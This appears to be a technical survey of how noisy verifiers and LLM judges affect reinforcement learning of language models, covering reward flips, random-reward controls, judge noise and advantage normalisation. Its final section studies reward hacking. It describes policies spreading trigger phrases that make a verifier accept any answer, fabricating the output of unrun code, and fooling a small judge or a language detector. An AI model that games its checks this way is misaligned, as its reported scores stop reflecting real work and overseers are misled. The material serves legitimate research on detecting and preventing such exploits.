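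At error rates up to 20%, the average loss is under a point, but the intervals include losses of nearly three points. The intervals reflect only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so the uncertainty about new problems is larger. The paper says that these results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

A separate penalty for missing code probably made the policy look more robust to the noise. A response without a properly marked block of code received −0.25, and the noise did not affect this penalty. Early in training, many responses ran out of tokens before reaching any code, so a policy could improve a good deal just by finishing its responses. Even with half the groups flipped, the best scores averaged 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. It is unclear from the records how much of the gain in the other runs came from finishing and how much from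 better programs.

The formula (1 − 2f)Â also describes only the update before clipping. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently once token probabilities have moved, so flipping a batch's rewards no longer exactly reverses the update after the first few gradient steps.

Plesner and colleagues also tried to compare false positives with false negatives, using 25 combinations of the two rates, but their experiment could not show which kind of error does more harm. The program made one false-positive decision and one false-negative decision for the entire group. If only one of the errors occurred, all the pass-or-fail scores became identical and the test results gave no signal. If both occurred, the advantages reversed. Swapping the two rates does not change the chances of these outcomes.

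Finally, they replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and ended at 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the programs that the 4-billion-parameter judge accepted were less often correct. Each judge had one run and graded a different policy's programs, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. But with the smaller judge, the true score fell while the judge's score rose, which random errors with a positive J should not cause. This suggests that the policy had found a kind of incorrect program that the smaller judge accepted.

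### Flipping questions in mathematics

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found even greater tolerance in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems, with four responses to each, and flipped all the rewards for a randomly chosen share of the problems. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of problems, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. Training collapsed when they flipped the rewards for half the problems.

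At a flip rate of 40%, J is only 0.2, so the average update is a fifth of the size it would be without flips. Lv and colleagues suggest that the policy still lost little accuracy because responses with wrong answers contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does some good. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded the policy for using 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

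The phrase experiment suggests that the 72.02% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the climb from 5% needed no information about correctness. The low starting score probably reflects trouble presenting answers as well as trouble with mathematics. Peak scores were 5.6 points higher with clean rewards than with the phrase reward, and 1.8 points higher with flipped rewards, about a third as much. The fraction is rough because it relies on peak scores, but it suggests that 40% noise is far from harmless.

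Lv and colleagues did not test flips of individual responses, arguing that these would only make rewards sparser and slow learning. That is a fair description of randomly rejecting correct responses, but individual flips also reward wrong ones. In the MBPP results, individual flips did more damage than group flips at the same rate.

Noise tolerance also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment with 30% of questions flipped. At that rate J is 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weaker reasoning, and the Llama model did worse than Qwen even with clean rewards. The theory describes only the average update, not the variation around it. A model that rarely succeeds gets little signal from each batch, so this variation may push it into a state it cannot recover from before the average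 update has time to improve it.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) points out that real answer checkers are usually deterministic, so a wrong entry in an answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time the prompt comes up. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors on every pass through the data, so a prompt with a flipped verdict in one epoch probably had a correct one in the next. Persistent errors don't average out like this, so experiments that redraw the noise are likely to understate the harm they do.

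### When coin tosses raised the score

If J is zero, the expected update is zero and accuracy should not systematically improve. In 2025, a University of Washington group and its collaborators rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

Other uninformative rewards worked too. Lambert, who helped with the study, gives early figures in the Interconnects blog post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Rewarding any response that put an answer in the required box added 19.8 points, rewarding only answers labelled incorrect added 21.2, and random rewards added 15.8.

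Part of the incorrect-label result arises because some of the "incorrect" answers were actually correct. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers and removed 16.4% of them, because they matched a correct answer that the original key lacked or the checker had failed to recognise. They also trained with answer keys filled with random numbers, and the policy's accuracy fell below its starting level. The theory does not explain that fall, because a random number matches the correct answer about as rarely as it matches any particular wrong one, so J is close to zero and the average update should be too.

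The coin-toss result needs another explanation, and researchers have proposed several.

The Washington group attributed the gains from random rewards to the clipping rule. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but clipping lets likely tokens gain more probability per batch than rare ones, so the policy's common behaviors might become more frequent at the expense of rarer ones. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and this helps it with mathematics. The share of its responses with such code rose from 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards. Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing from the same rewards, perhaps because they had no equally useful behavior to strengthen.

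Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They bound the bias that clipping adds to the update and conclude that this bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more confident and its responses less varied, but greater confidence alone does not guarantee better answers. The algebra in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* supports a similar conclusion. When half of all groups are flipped, the expected clipped objective reduces to a penalty, unrelated to correctness, on tokens whose probability has moved outside the clipping range.

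Qwen2.5-Math's training data may have been contaminated with test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gave models the opening of MATH-500 problems and asked for the rest. The Qwen model reproduced the missing text for 54.60% of problems, compared with 3.80% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this, hypothesizing that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Contamination would explain large gains by one family of models on an old public benchmark, but it less easily explains Chen and colleagues' report of similar gains in Llama and QwQ models.

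**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues propose instead that the outcome depends on how often coin-toss rewards disagree with the true ones, and therefore on how capable the policy already is. A strong policy writes mostly correct responses, so most of what a random reward reinforces is correct. This explanation is also incomplete, because the coin toss punishes correct responses as often as it rewards them. The gains are also disputed. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

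The most recent explanation focuses on the model and the prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem. The outcomes differed sharply, although neither version contained a problem to solve. Two models trained on identical responses and identical random rewards also changed by different amounts. The paper concludes that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates then reinforce it.

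These explanations overlap more than the debate suggests. In each, the improvement comes from something the model could already do, whether recalling an answer, writing code or following a mathematical style. None requires a coin-toss reward to carry information about correctness, so the J analysis still describes what the reward teaches. It cannot predict a benchmark score, because training also changes the policy in other ways.

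### Random-reward controls

An experiment on verifier noise therefore needs a run with random rewards as well as a run with clean ones. Coin-toss rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so the correctness of the rewards added only 7.7 points. If a noisy verifier had raised the score by 25 points, it would have kept 3.6 of those 7.7 points, or 47%. Without the random-reward run, it would seem to have kept 25 of 29.1 points, or 86%.

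The control matters much less in the Python experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, where random rewards added only 0.6 points, but researchers can't know in advance whether this will hold for a new combination of model and benchmark. The control is informative only if it matches the main run in everything except the verdicts, including the prompts, the clipping limits, the treatment of overlong responses and any penalty for bad formatting. In the MBPP experiments, the run with half the groups flipped served as this control and showed how much the model could learn from the formatting penalty alone.

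A reward for format alone is a useful second control. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, a policy trained on answers that were actually wrong did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, so its apparent progress in mathematics did not require mathematical feedback.

A single run is not enough to judge the effect of random rewards, because when the average update is zero, nothing keeps the policy from drifting. In the four MBPP runs with half the groups flipped, the final scores averaged 0.347 with a standard deviation of 0.371. Someone who saw only one of those runs could have concluded that random rewards were harmless or that they destroyed the model.

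## Noise in graded judge scores

Many judges return a rating instead of a verdict, and a rating can be slightly too high or too low. The usual model treats it as true quality plus noise:

$$\tilde r_i=r^*_i+\xi_i$$

Here ξ_i averages zero for every response, has standard deviation σ_n, and is independent from one response to the next. Random errors in pass-or-fail rewards shrink the average update by the factor J. Zero-mean noise in ratings does not shrink it, provided the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, because ξ has the same average for good and bad responses. It does make the update from any one group less reliable. (The model breaks down at the ends of the scale. A response that deserves a 10 can only get a score that is too low, so noise also narrows the gap between good responses and excellent ones.)

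Subtracting the group mean gives

$$\tilde r_i-\bar{\tilde r}=(r^*_i-\bar r^*)+(\xi_i-\bar\xi)$$

Subtracting the group's mean score removes any error that shifts every score in the group by the same amount, but it removes little of the independent noise. It multiplies that noise's variance by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, so in a group of eight, 94% of the noise's standard deviation remains.

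### How often the advantage has the wrong sign

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the standard deviation of true quality within a group divided by σ_n. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and a response lies d standard deviations of true quality from the group mean. Its advantage then has the right sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive this for d = 1. (Their ratio compares variances, so it is the square of the one used here.) The table applies the formula to groups of eight. The last column averages over all responses, assuming that true quality is normally distributed too.

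| Noise compared with true spread | Right sign, d = 1 | Right sign, d = 0.5 | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 98% | 86% | 85% |
| Equal | 86% | 70% | 75% |
| Twice as large | 70% | 61% | 65% |

A judge whose noise is twice the true spread still gives some information about most responses, since a coin toss would be right only 50% of the time. Its mistakes also fall mainly on responses near the group mean, whose true advantages are small.

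Zheng, Yang and colleagues call their figures a best case, partly because most responses lie closer to the mean than d = 1 and real judges also have systematic biases. They add that errors on responses to the same prompt are correlated. This correlation seems to be a problem only when some but not all of the responses share an error, for instance because those responses use the same layout.

### How noisy ratings are

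*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) measured the noise in a setting close to training. Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 general prompts, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge rated every response sixteen times on a scale of 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1. The paper reports the agreement between the sixteen rankings of each prompt's eight responses as Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The median W was 0.614, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between two rankings of the same responses, and very roughly to an SNR of 1.2.

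For some responses, the standard deviation of the sixteen ratings reached about 4.5, close to the largest value possible on this scale. The judge gave these responses nearly the lowest rating about half the time and nearly the highest the rest. The instructions probably contributed, because they told the judge to give the lowest score if a response violated any of five requirements, such as factual accuracy. One uncertain decision could therefore move the rating across the whole scale. The judge also had at most 64 tokens for its answer, which left little room for reasoning.

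Other judges are much more consistent. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on rubric items for 10 fixed responses, ten times each, with an agreement rate of 0.983. If that is the chance that two runs give the same verdict on an item, the noise in a score from seven equally weighted items would have a standard deviation of about 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming independent errors. Ten responses is a small sample, but the contrast with the 1-to-10 ratings is large, which suggests that noise depends heavily on what the judge has to decide.

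### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose eight responses are equally good, but a judge scores seven of them 0.7 and the other 0.8. The group mean is 0.7125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so GRPO gives the response scored 0.8 an advantage of 0.0875/0.033, or +2.65. The only correct answer in a group of eight graded pass or fail gets the same advantage. If the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the response scored 0.8 gets an advantage of 0.0875, while the only correct answer gets 0.875, ten times as much.

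The result would be the same if the lucky response had scored 0.701. When all the responses in a group are equally good, any spread in their scores is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales that noise to a standard deviation of 1, however small it was. A less noisy judge therefore doesn't help with such a group unless it gives them all exactly the same score.

In groups with real differences, the division shrinks the signal instead. The observed standard deviation includes the noise, so in a large group a response one standard deviation above the mean gets an average advantage of

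$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}}$$

This is 1 for a noiseless judge, 0.71 when the noise equals the true spread, and 0.45 when the noise is twice the true spread. Noise doesn't change the overall size of the advantages, so it makes up half their variance when it equals the true spread and four-fifths when it is twice as large.

A bound in *RAGEN-2* by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), a study of language-model agents, explains why subtracting the mean alone is safer for nearly tied groups. The group's contribution to the gradient is the average of advantage times ∇ log π, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

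$$\|g\|\;\le\;C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde r)}$$

C depends on the size of ∇ log π and not on the rewards. When the scores barely differ, the update must be small. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the square root, so the limit becomes C for every group whose scores are not all equal.

Wang and colleagues draw a different lesson from the bound and drop the prompts with the lowest reward variance from each update. A KL penalty is equally strong on every prompt, so it outweighs the reward on low-variance prompts. With a 3-billion-parameter policy trained by PPO, filtering raised the average success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. But the filter works only if the variance comes from the policy's choices. In FrozenLake, a game in which the player slips at random on ice, filtering clearly helped when up to half of the moves were random, but gave no advantage when 80% or more were.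 A noisy judge would probably make the filter fail in the same way, because it gives high variance to groups of responses with no real differences.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the division by the standard deviation when they trained Llama models against a learned reward model, arguing that it amplifies noise in dense rewards, which take many values instead of two. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed it for another reason. They trained a model to forecast events and rewarded its stated probabilities with the Brier score, which measures squared error and on average rewards honest probabilities most. Subtracting the mean preserves that property, but dividing by the standard deviation doesn't, because the scores spread out more after some outcomes than after others.

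Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the policy's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. The forecasts' scores differ four times as much if the event does not happen as they do if it happens. The division therefore cuts the relative weight of a non-event to a quarter, and the policy learns as if the chance were about 94%. In their experiments, the division made the probability scores worse and hardly changed how often the outcome forecast as most likely occurred.

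Dividing by the group's standard deviation does little harm when rewards are pass-or-fail. In a group of eight responses that includes both passes and failures, the standard deviation lies between 0.331 and 0.5. Dividing by it is therefore within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. Graded rewards have no such minimum standard deviation. Their policy recommended films, and one candidate reward was the share of people answering a request who had named the film. If one list in eight contains a film that one person in 40 named, and the others contain no film that anyone named, the division gives that list an advantage of +2.65, the same as if all 40 had named the film.

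One of their runs with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A run with a different model and a length control trained normally, so they treat the forty-fold magnification as a worst case. The division is harmless for graded scores if every group has about the same spread, because it then only changes the learning rate.

A practical reason for keeping it is that developers often mix tasks whose rewards have different scales, and without some rescaling the task with the most widely spread scores dominates the update. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise. If that deviation is 0.2, the lucky response above gets an advantage of 0.44 instead of 2.65.

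### A screening test for judges

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how Thomson Reuters and its partners trained a model for legal, tax and news work from an open-weight one. Most of the rewards came from judges, and the team used the SNR to reject unpromising judge configurations before training. The test has four steps:

1. Take a fixed set of prompts with several responses to each, and have the judge score every response several times with the same settings.
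2. Compute the variance of the repeated scores for each response and average it over all responses. This estimates the noise variance, σ_n².
3. Pick one score at random for each response, as training would, compute the variance within each group, and average that over groups and random picks. Call it σ_obs².
4. Subtract the noise variance from σ_obs² to get the variance of the expected scores, and take the ratio of standard deviations:

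$$\mathrm{SNR}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2}{\sigma_n^2}-1}$$

Subtracting the noise variance matters because single scores differ even when the responses are equally good. Suppose the scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.15 and repeated scores of one response have a standard deviation of 0.12. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.25. Subtracting the noise variance first gives a signal of √(0.0225 − 0.0144), or 0.09, and an SNR of 0.75. A judge that scored at random would have an uncorrected ratio of 1 and a corrected ratio of about 0.

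The team used the test to compare judge models, grading prompts, levels of reasoning effort and numbers of criteria per call. It used the SNR as a filter and did not try to maximise it, because a consistent judge can still disagree with experts. Chen, Parker and colleagues say the SNR was an imperfect predictor of whether a reward would improve during training. However, their account of the test includes no SNR values for Thomson's own rewards and no cut-off for rejecting a judge, so other developers cannot tell how low a ratio is too low. For the smaller model, the reward for understandable research reports climbed steadily during training from about 0.91 to 0.95, while the reward for completeness stayed noisy and fairly flat. The team suggests that clarity is easier to improve, but a lower SNR for completeness could also explain the difference.

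The SNR depends on both the judge and the responses it scores. If training makes the responses to a prompt more alike in quality, the signal shrinks and the SNR falls, even though the judge has not changed. A configuration that passes before training may therefore fail later.

### What re-scoring misses

A judge that always gives the same text the same score has no re-scoring noise, so its SNR is infinite, but its scores can still be unreliable if they change when the same content is presented differently. Zheng, Yang and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, changing the order, wording or layout but not the plan. They had three judges score every version at temperature 0. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical scores to identical text, but its scores for different versions of the same medium-quality plan for eight people had a variance of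 1.67, or a standard deviation of 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. In one case, discussing the same three travellers in a different order raised the score from 3.5 to 5.5.

Responses in training differ in wording and order, so any effect of these differences on the judge's scores enters the advantages, as re-scoring noise does. If the judge consistently gives higher scores to a particular order, the policy can also learn to use that order. Re-scoring reworded versions alongside exact copies would make the screening test more informative, but someone has to check that the rewording leaves quality unchanged.

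Zheng, Yang and colleagues trace part of the variation to the way a judge weighs conflicting interests. They model an overall score as a weighted sum of how well the plan suits each traveller, u_i, with a small error in every part:

$$\tilde r=\sum_i (w_i+\eta_i)(u_i+\delta_i)+\epsilon$$

Here w_i is the intended weight of traveller i, η_i is the drift in that weight, δ_i is the error in judging the traveller's satisfaction, and ε is whatever error remains. If the three kinds of error are independent of one another, and the satisfaction errors are independent across travellers, the variance of the score is

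$$\underbrace{\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_{\delta_i}^2}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_i \eta_i u_i\Big]}_{\text{weighting}}+\underbrace{\sigma_\epsilon^2}_{\text{residual}}+\underbrace{\sum_i\sigma_{\eta_i}^2\sigma_{\delta_i}^2}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The weighting term depends on how unequally the plan satisfies the travellers. If a judge moves a tenth of the total weight from a traveller with a satisfaction score of 8 to one with a score of 2, the overall score drops by 0.6. If both travellers score 5, the overall score stays the same. The same algebra should apply to a judge that reads a whole rubric and returns one rating, with criteria in place of travellers. A response that is excellent on some criteria and poor on others would then get the least stable score.

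Weight drift had a modest measured effect, explaining 2% to 7% of the variance in Gemini's scores. With eight travellers, it moved a typical score by 14% of the standard deviation among versions of the same plan, and one score in twenty by 38% or more. Replacing the judge's weights with equal ones cut the variance from 0.96 to 0.72 for eight travellers but made little difference for two.

Their remedy, DECOMPR, fixes the weights before scoring any response, based on how demanding each traveller's requirements are, and judges each traveller's satisfaction separately. A 30-billion-parameter policy trained with DECOMPR scored 7.07 for group utility on 650 planning tasks, compared with 6.50 for a policy trained on direct overall ratings and 6.17 before reinforcement learning. But DECOMPR also checks facts with tools and constraints with code, so the fixed weights may account for little of the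 improvement. A more stable reward also did not always produce a better policy. Scoring five general qualities with fixed weights roughly halved the variance for eight travellers, from 1.57 to 0.82, but the policy trained that way scored only 6.31.

The Thomson team also split overall judgments into separate criteria, because the implicit trade-offs varied between runs. For reasoning, drafting and transactional tasks, its judge rates four to six criteria from 1 to 7, and code takes their geometric mean so that one weak criterion pulls the score down. As a result, noise on weak criteria affects the score more. With five criteria, misrating one as 2 instead of 1 raises the mean by 15%, while misrating it as 7 instead of 6 raises the mean by 3%.

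### Coarse and fine scales

A coarse scale hides small judge errors, but it also hides small differences in quality, so more groups of responses get identical scores and produce no update. A finer scale breaks these ties, though it may break them at random.

Suppose a judge scores responses in whole numbers on a ten-point scale, and its impression of quality has a noise standard deviation of 0.3 points before rounding. If eight responses all deserve 7.0, each gets a 7 about 90% of the time, and all eight tie in about 45% of groups. If they all deserve 7.5, each is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and all eight almost never tie. If the judge instead reports two decimal places, hardly any group ties, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives nearly every group full-sized advantages, even when its responses don't differ in quality.

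The rating scale should therefore depend on the advantage formula. Fine ratings are reasonable when the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, since small score differences then have small effects. When the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, a coarser scale is safer, because only exact ties stop the algorithm from acting on noise. A filter that discards tied groups, like the one in *DAPO*, does not help with fine ratings because they rarely tie.

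### Ordinal decomposition

ODRPO (Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization) keeps the fine rating but processes it as a series of pass-or-fail tests. For ratings from 1 to 10, it works as follows:

1. For each threshold k, record whether each response's rating is at least k. A response rated 7 passes thresholds 1 to 7 and fails 8 to 10.
2. At each threshold, subtract the share of the group that passed and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO would for a pass-or-fail reward.
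3. Multiply the result for each threshold by a weight w_k and add them up. Thresholds that every response passes or fails contribute nothing.
4. Rescale the totals across the whole batch.

The number of thresholds a response passes equals its rating, so without the division and the weights this would simply return the rating minus the group mean. The division at each threshold is what makes the method different. The best-performing weights, called Gini-Median, are

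$$w_k=\sqrt{k}\,\Big(0.1+4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\,e^{-\max(M-k,\,0)/2}\Big)$$

where μ_k is the share of the group that passes threshold k and M is the group's median rating. They favour thresholds that split the group evenly and reduce the weight of those below the median.

The idea is that noise usually affects only a few thresholds. A response that deserves a 7 may fail the threshold at 7 or pass the one at 8, but it rarely fails the one at 3. In an example with a large error, four responses get a 6, three get a 7, and an eighth that also deserves a 7 gets a 1. The table gives the advantages before any rescaling across the batch.

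| Method | Rated 7 | Rated 6 | Wrongly rated 1 | Penalty for the 1 ÷ gap between 7 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.67 | +0.13 | −2.56 | 4.8 |
| ODRPO, equal weights | +3.18 | +1.12 | −14.00 | 6.8 |
| ODRPO, Gini-Median weights | +4.76 | −0.91 | −10.65 | 1.9 |

With correct ratings, GRPO would have separated the 7s from the 6s by 2.0. The wrong rating inflates the standard deviation and cuts this gap to 0.54. Splitting the rating into thresholds keeps the gap at 2.07, but the misrated response fails six extra thresholds and gets a penalty for each. Only the weights reduce the wrong rating's influence relative to the gap.

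ODRPO doesn't help with the lucky response described earlier. If seven responses get a 7 and one gets an 8, only the threshold at 8 separates them. With equal weights, the lucky response receives an advantage of +2.65, just as in GRPO. Gini-Median gives that threshold about half the weight it would have if it split the group evenly.

Patel and colleagues also argue that ODRPO has a clearer objective than GRPO. They show that with more than two possible rewards, GRPO's average update is not always the gradient of a single quantity. With equal weights and large groups, ODRPO maximises the sum over thresholds of arcsin √P_k, where P_k is the probability of a rating of at least k. This extends the arcsine objective that GRPO has for pass-or-fail rewards. As they acknowledge, the guarantee does not cover Gini-Median weights or the rescaling across the batch, so it does not apply to the version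 with the best results.

ODRPO was compared with GRPO and with MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for one pass through the UltraFeedback prompts. In the four comparisons, Gini-Median weights raised the average score on tests of factual grounding, chat quality and instruction-following by 0.65 to 1.46 points, with no measurable extra training time. The largest relative gain was 14.8%, on factual grounding, where the score rose from 14.2% to 16.3%.

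The improvements in all four comparisons are encouraging but small. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over GRPO on the chat test was 1.2 points, while a win rate near 57% on its 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points. GRPO's reward also crashed partway through that run, which may have lowered its final scores. ODRPO averaged 47.8% on the three tests with equal weights and 48.1% with Gini-Median, compared with 46.9% for GRPO. Most of the gain therefore came without the weights that limit the effect of a bad rating, so it is doubtful that protection from outliers explains the improvement.

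### Scoring each response several times

Averaging m independent ratings of a response divides the noise variance by m. If the noise and the true scores have the same standard deviation, averaging four ratings halves the noise's standard deviation. A response whose true score is one standard deviation above the group mean then gets an advantage with the right sign 98% of the time, compared with 86% for a single rating.

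To compare this remedy with ODRPO, Patel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using the most common of 1, 8, 16 or 32 ratings as the reward. Under MaxRL, the win rate on the chat test rose from 53.2% with one rating to a peak of 54.6% with sixteen. ODRPO with Gini-Median weights reached 57.2% with a single rating. They conclude that ODRPO does better than oversampling, which requires many more ratings.

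The comparison overstates ODRPO's advantage because it uses MaxRL, the weaker baseline. Plain GRPO with one rating reached 56.9% on the same test, also well above MaxRL with sixteen. Nobody ran GRPO with repeated ratings. ODRPO improved to 59.8% with 32 ratings, so splitting the rating into thresholds does not replace averaging. Sixteen ratings should remove most of the re-scoring noise, even though taking the most common rating uses less of the information than taking the mean. MaxRL's small gain may therefore indicate that this noise was not the main limit on the policy's performance.

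Averaging repeated scores removes only the part of the error that changes between runs. Zheng, Yang and colleagues note that the average converges on the judge's typical weighting of the travellers, which may differ from what the designer wanted.

Using judge calls to score new responses may also help more than re-scoring existing ones. Suppose the judge's noise is as large as the true spread in quality, the algorithm subtracts only the mean score, and the budget allows 32 judge calls per prompt. Scoring 32 responses once each gives an average update with less than half the variance of one from eight responses scored four times each, because the extra responses average out differences in quality as well as noise. Re-scoring makes more sense when responses are expensive to generate, as with long research reports or agents that run for an hour.

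## Systematic judge errors and reward hacking

Scoring more responses reduces the effect of random errors, because those errors cancel on average. It doesn't help with an error that the policy can learn to trigger. Such an error can determine the outcome of training even though it may be so rare at the start that someone auditing the verifier could easily miss it.

### How a rare error spreads

Suppose a policy solves 20% of problems, and 2% of its responses contain a stock phrase that makes the verifier accept them, right or wrong. The verifier makes no other mistakes. If the phrase is equally common in right and wrong responses, the false positive rate is 2% and J is 0.98, which is nearly perfect. But the verifier accepts every response with the phrase and only 20% of the others. In a group of eight where the verifier rejects the other seven, a response with the phrase gets an advantage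 of +2.65. The update makes the phrase more common, so it appears in more groups at the next step.

Let f be the share of responses with the phrase, q the chance that the verifier accepts them, and s the share of the other responses that are correct. The average reward is

$$R=fq+(1-f)s$$

Using the phrase more often raises R at the rate q − s, which is 0.8 at the start of this example. Solving more problems without the phrase raises R at the rate 1 − f, so correctness adds less to R as the phrase spreads. Once every response contains the phrase, the verifier accepts everything, and its false positive rate has risen from 2% to 100%. All the advantages are then zero and learning stops.

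The policy learns to answer accurately and to write the phrase at the same time. If it becomes accurate quickly, q − s shrinks before the phrase has spread far. Reward cannot reinforce the phrase if the policy never writes it. For a systematic false negative, q is close to zero, so the policy earns more reward by dropping whatever triggers the rejection.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to an exact verifier. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each of up to 500 steps, the policy wrote four responses to each of 64 new problems, and the exact verifier separately tracked true accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of two trained models on 500 further problems. Before training, their accuracy was 20.6% and 16.2% at the sampling temperature used in training.

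| Injected error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

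Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three kinds: delays, in which accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the clean result; plateaus, in which it stops rising at a lower level; and collapses, in which it falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, although OLMo's 80.0% fits that description only loosely. Systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses. Less random output could explain much of the gain in the plateaued Qwen runs, because the untrained Qwen model already solved 53.3% of problems at a lower temperature, which makes sampling less random.

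The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy learned the style of response in which each word normally appears, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answers. After "Certainly", it solved the problem step by step as before, but with "python" it wrote a program it could not run and then made up its output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature t. They compute each response's advantage A\* from the exact verifier's scores and average it over the set S_t of responses that contain the feature:

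$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*_i$$

A positive value means that responses with the feature are better than average. They then trained OLMo once for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
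| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. In the first run, the policy eventually repeated the instructions instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were rare, because they spread along with correct answers. A rare phrase with a negative one mostly disappeared, and training went almost normally. This is consistent with a race between learning arithmetic and the spread of the phrase, since the policy learned arithmetic before the phrase could dominate its responses.

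The harm clearly depends on both the conditional advantage and the starting frequency. Gupta and Joshi say it follows the product of the two, but that product predicts the harm poorly. Of these four phrases, "let me verify" did the least harm but has the second-lowest product.

The effect on training also depends on how often the trigger works. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word and learned almost normally. The formula for R suggests a reason. If q is 0.5, using the word becomes a disadvantage once the policy solves more than half of the problems without it.

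### Error structure and error rate

A verifier's average error rate at the start of training predicted little about the resulting policy in these experiments. In the clearest example, Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted nearly correct answers and halved its range of tolerance, so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low. The narrower verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start but trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. When the verifier accepted errors on both sides of the right answer, the policy still aimed at the middle, but accepting them on only one side seems to have taught it to overestimate or underestimate.

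At the other extreme, a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English had a false negative rate close to 100% at first, but it only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words.

The harm from a verifier's errors depends as much on the policy as on the verifier. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the error that destroyed the other two models had no effect on it. But it collapsed in most versions of the test where the verifier accepted nearly correct answers, an error that had previously caused only plateaus. Developers therefore cannot measure a verifier's safety on one model and assume the result holds for every other model.

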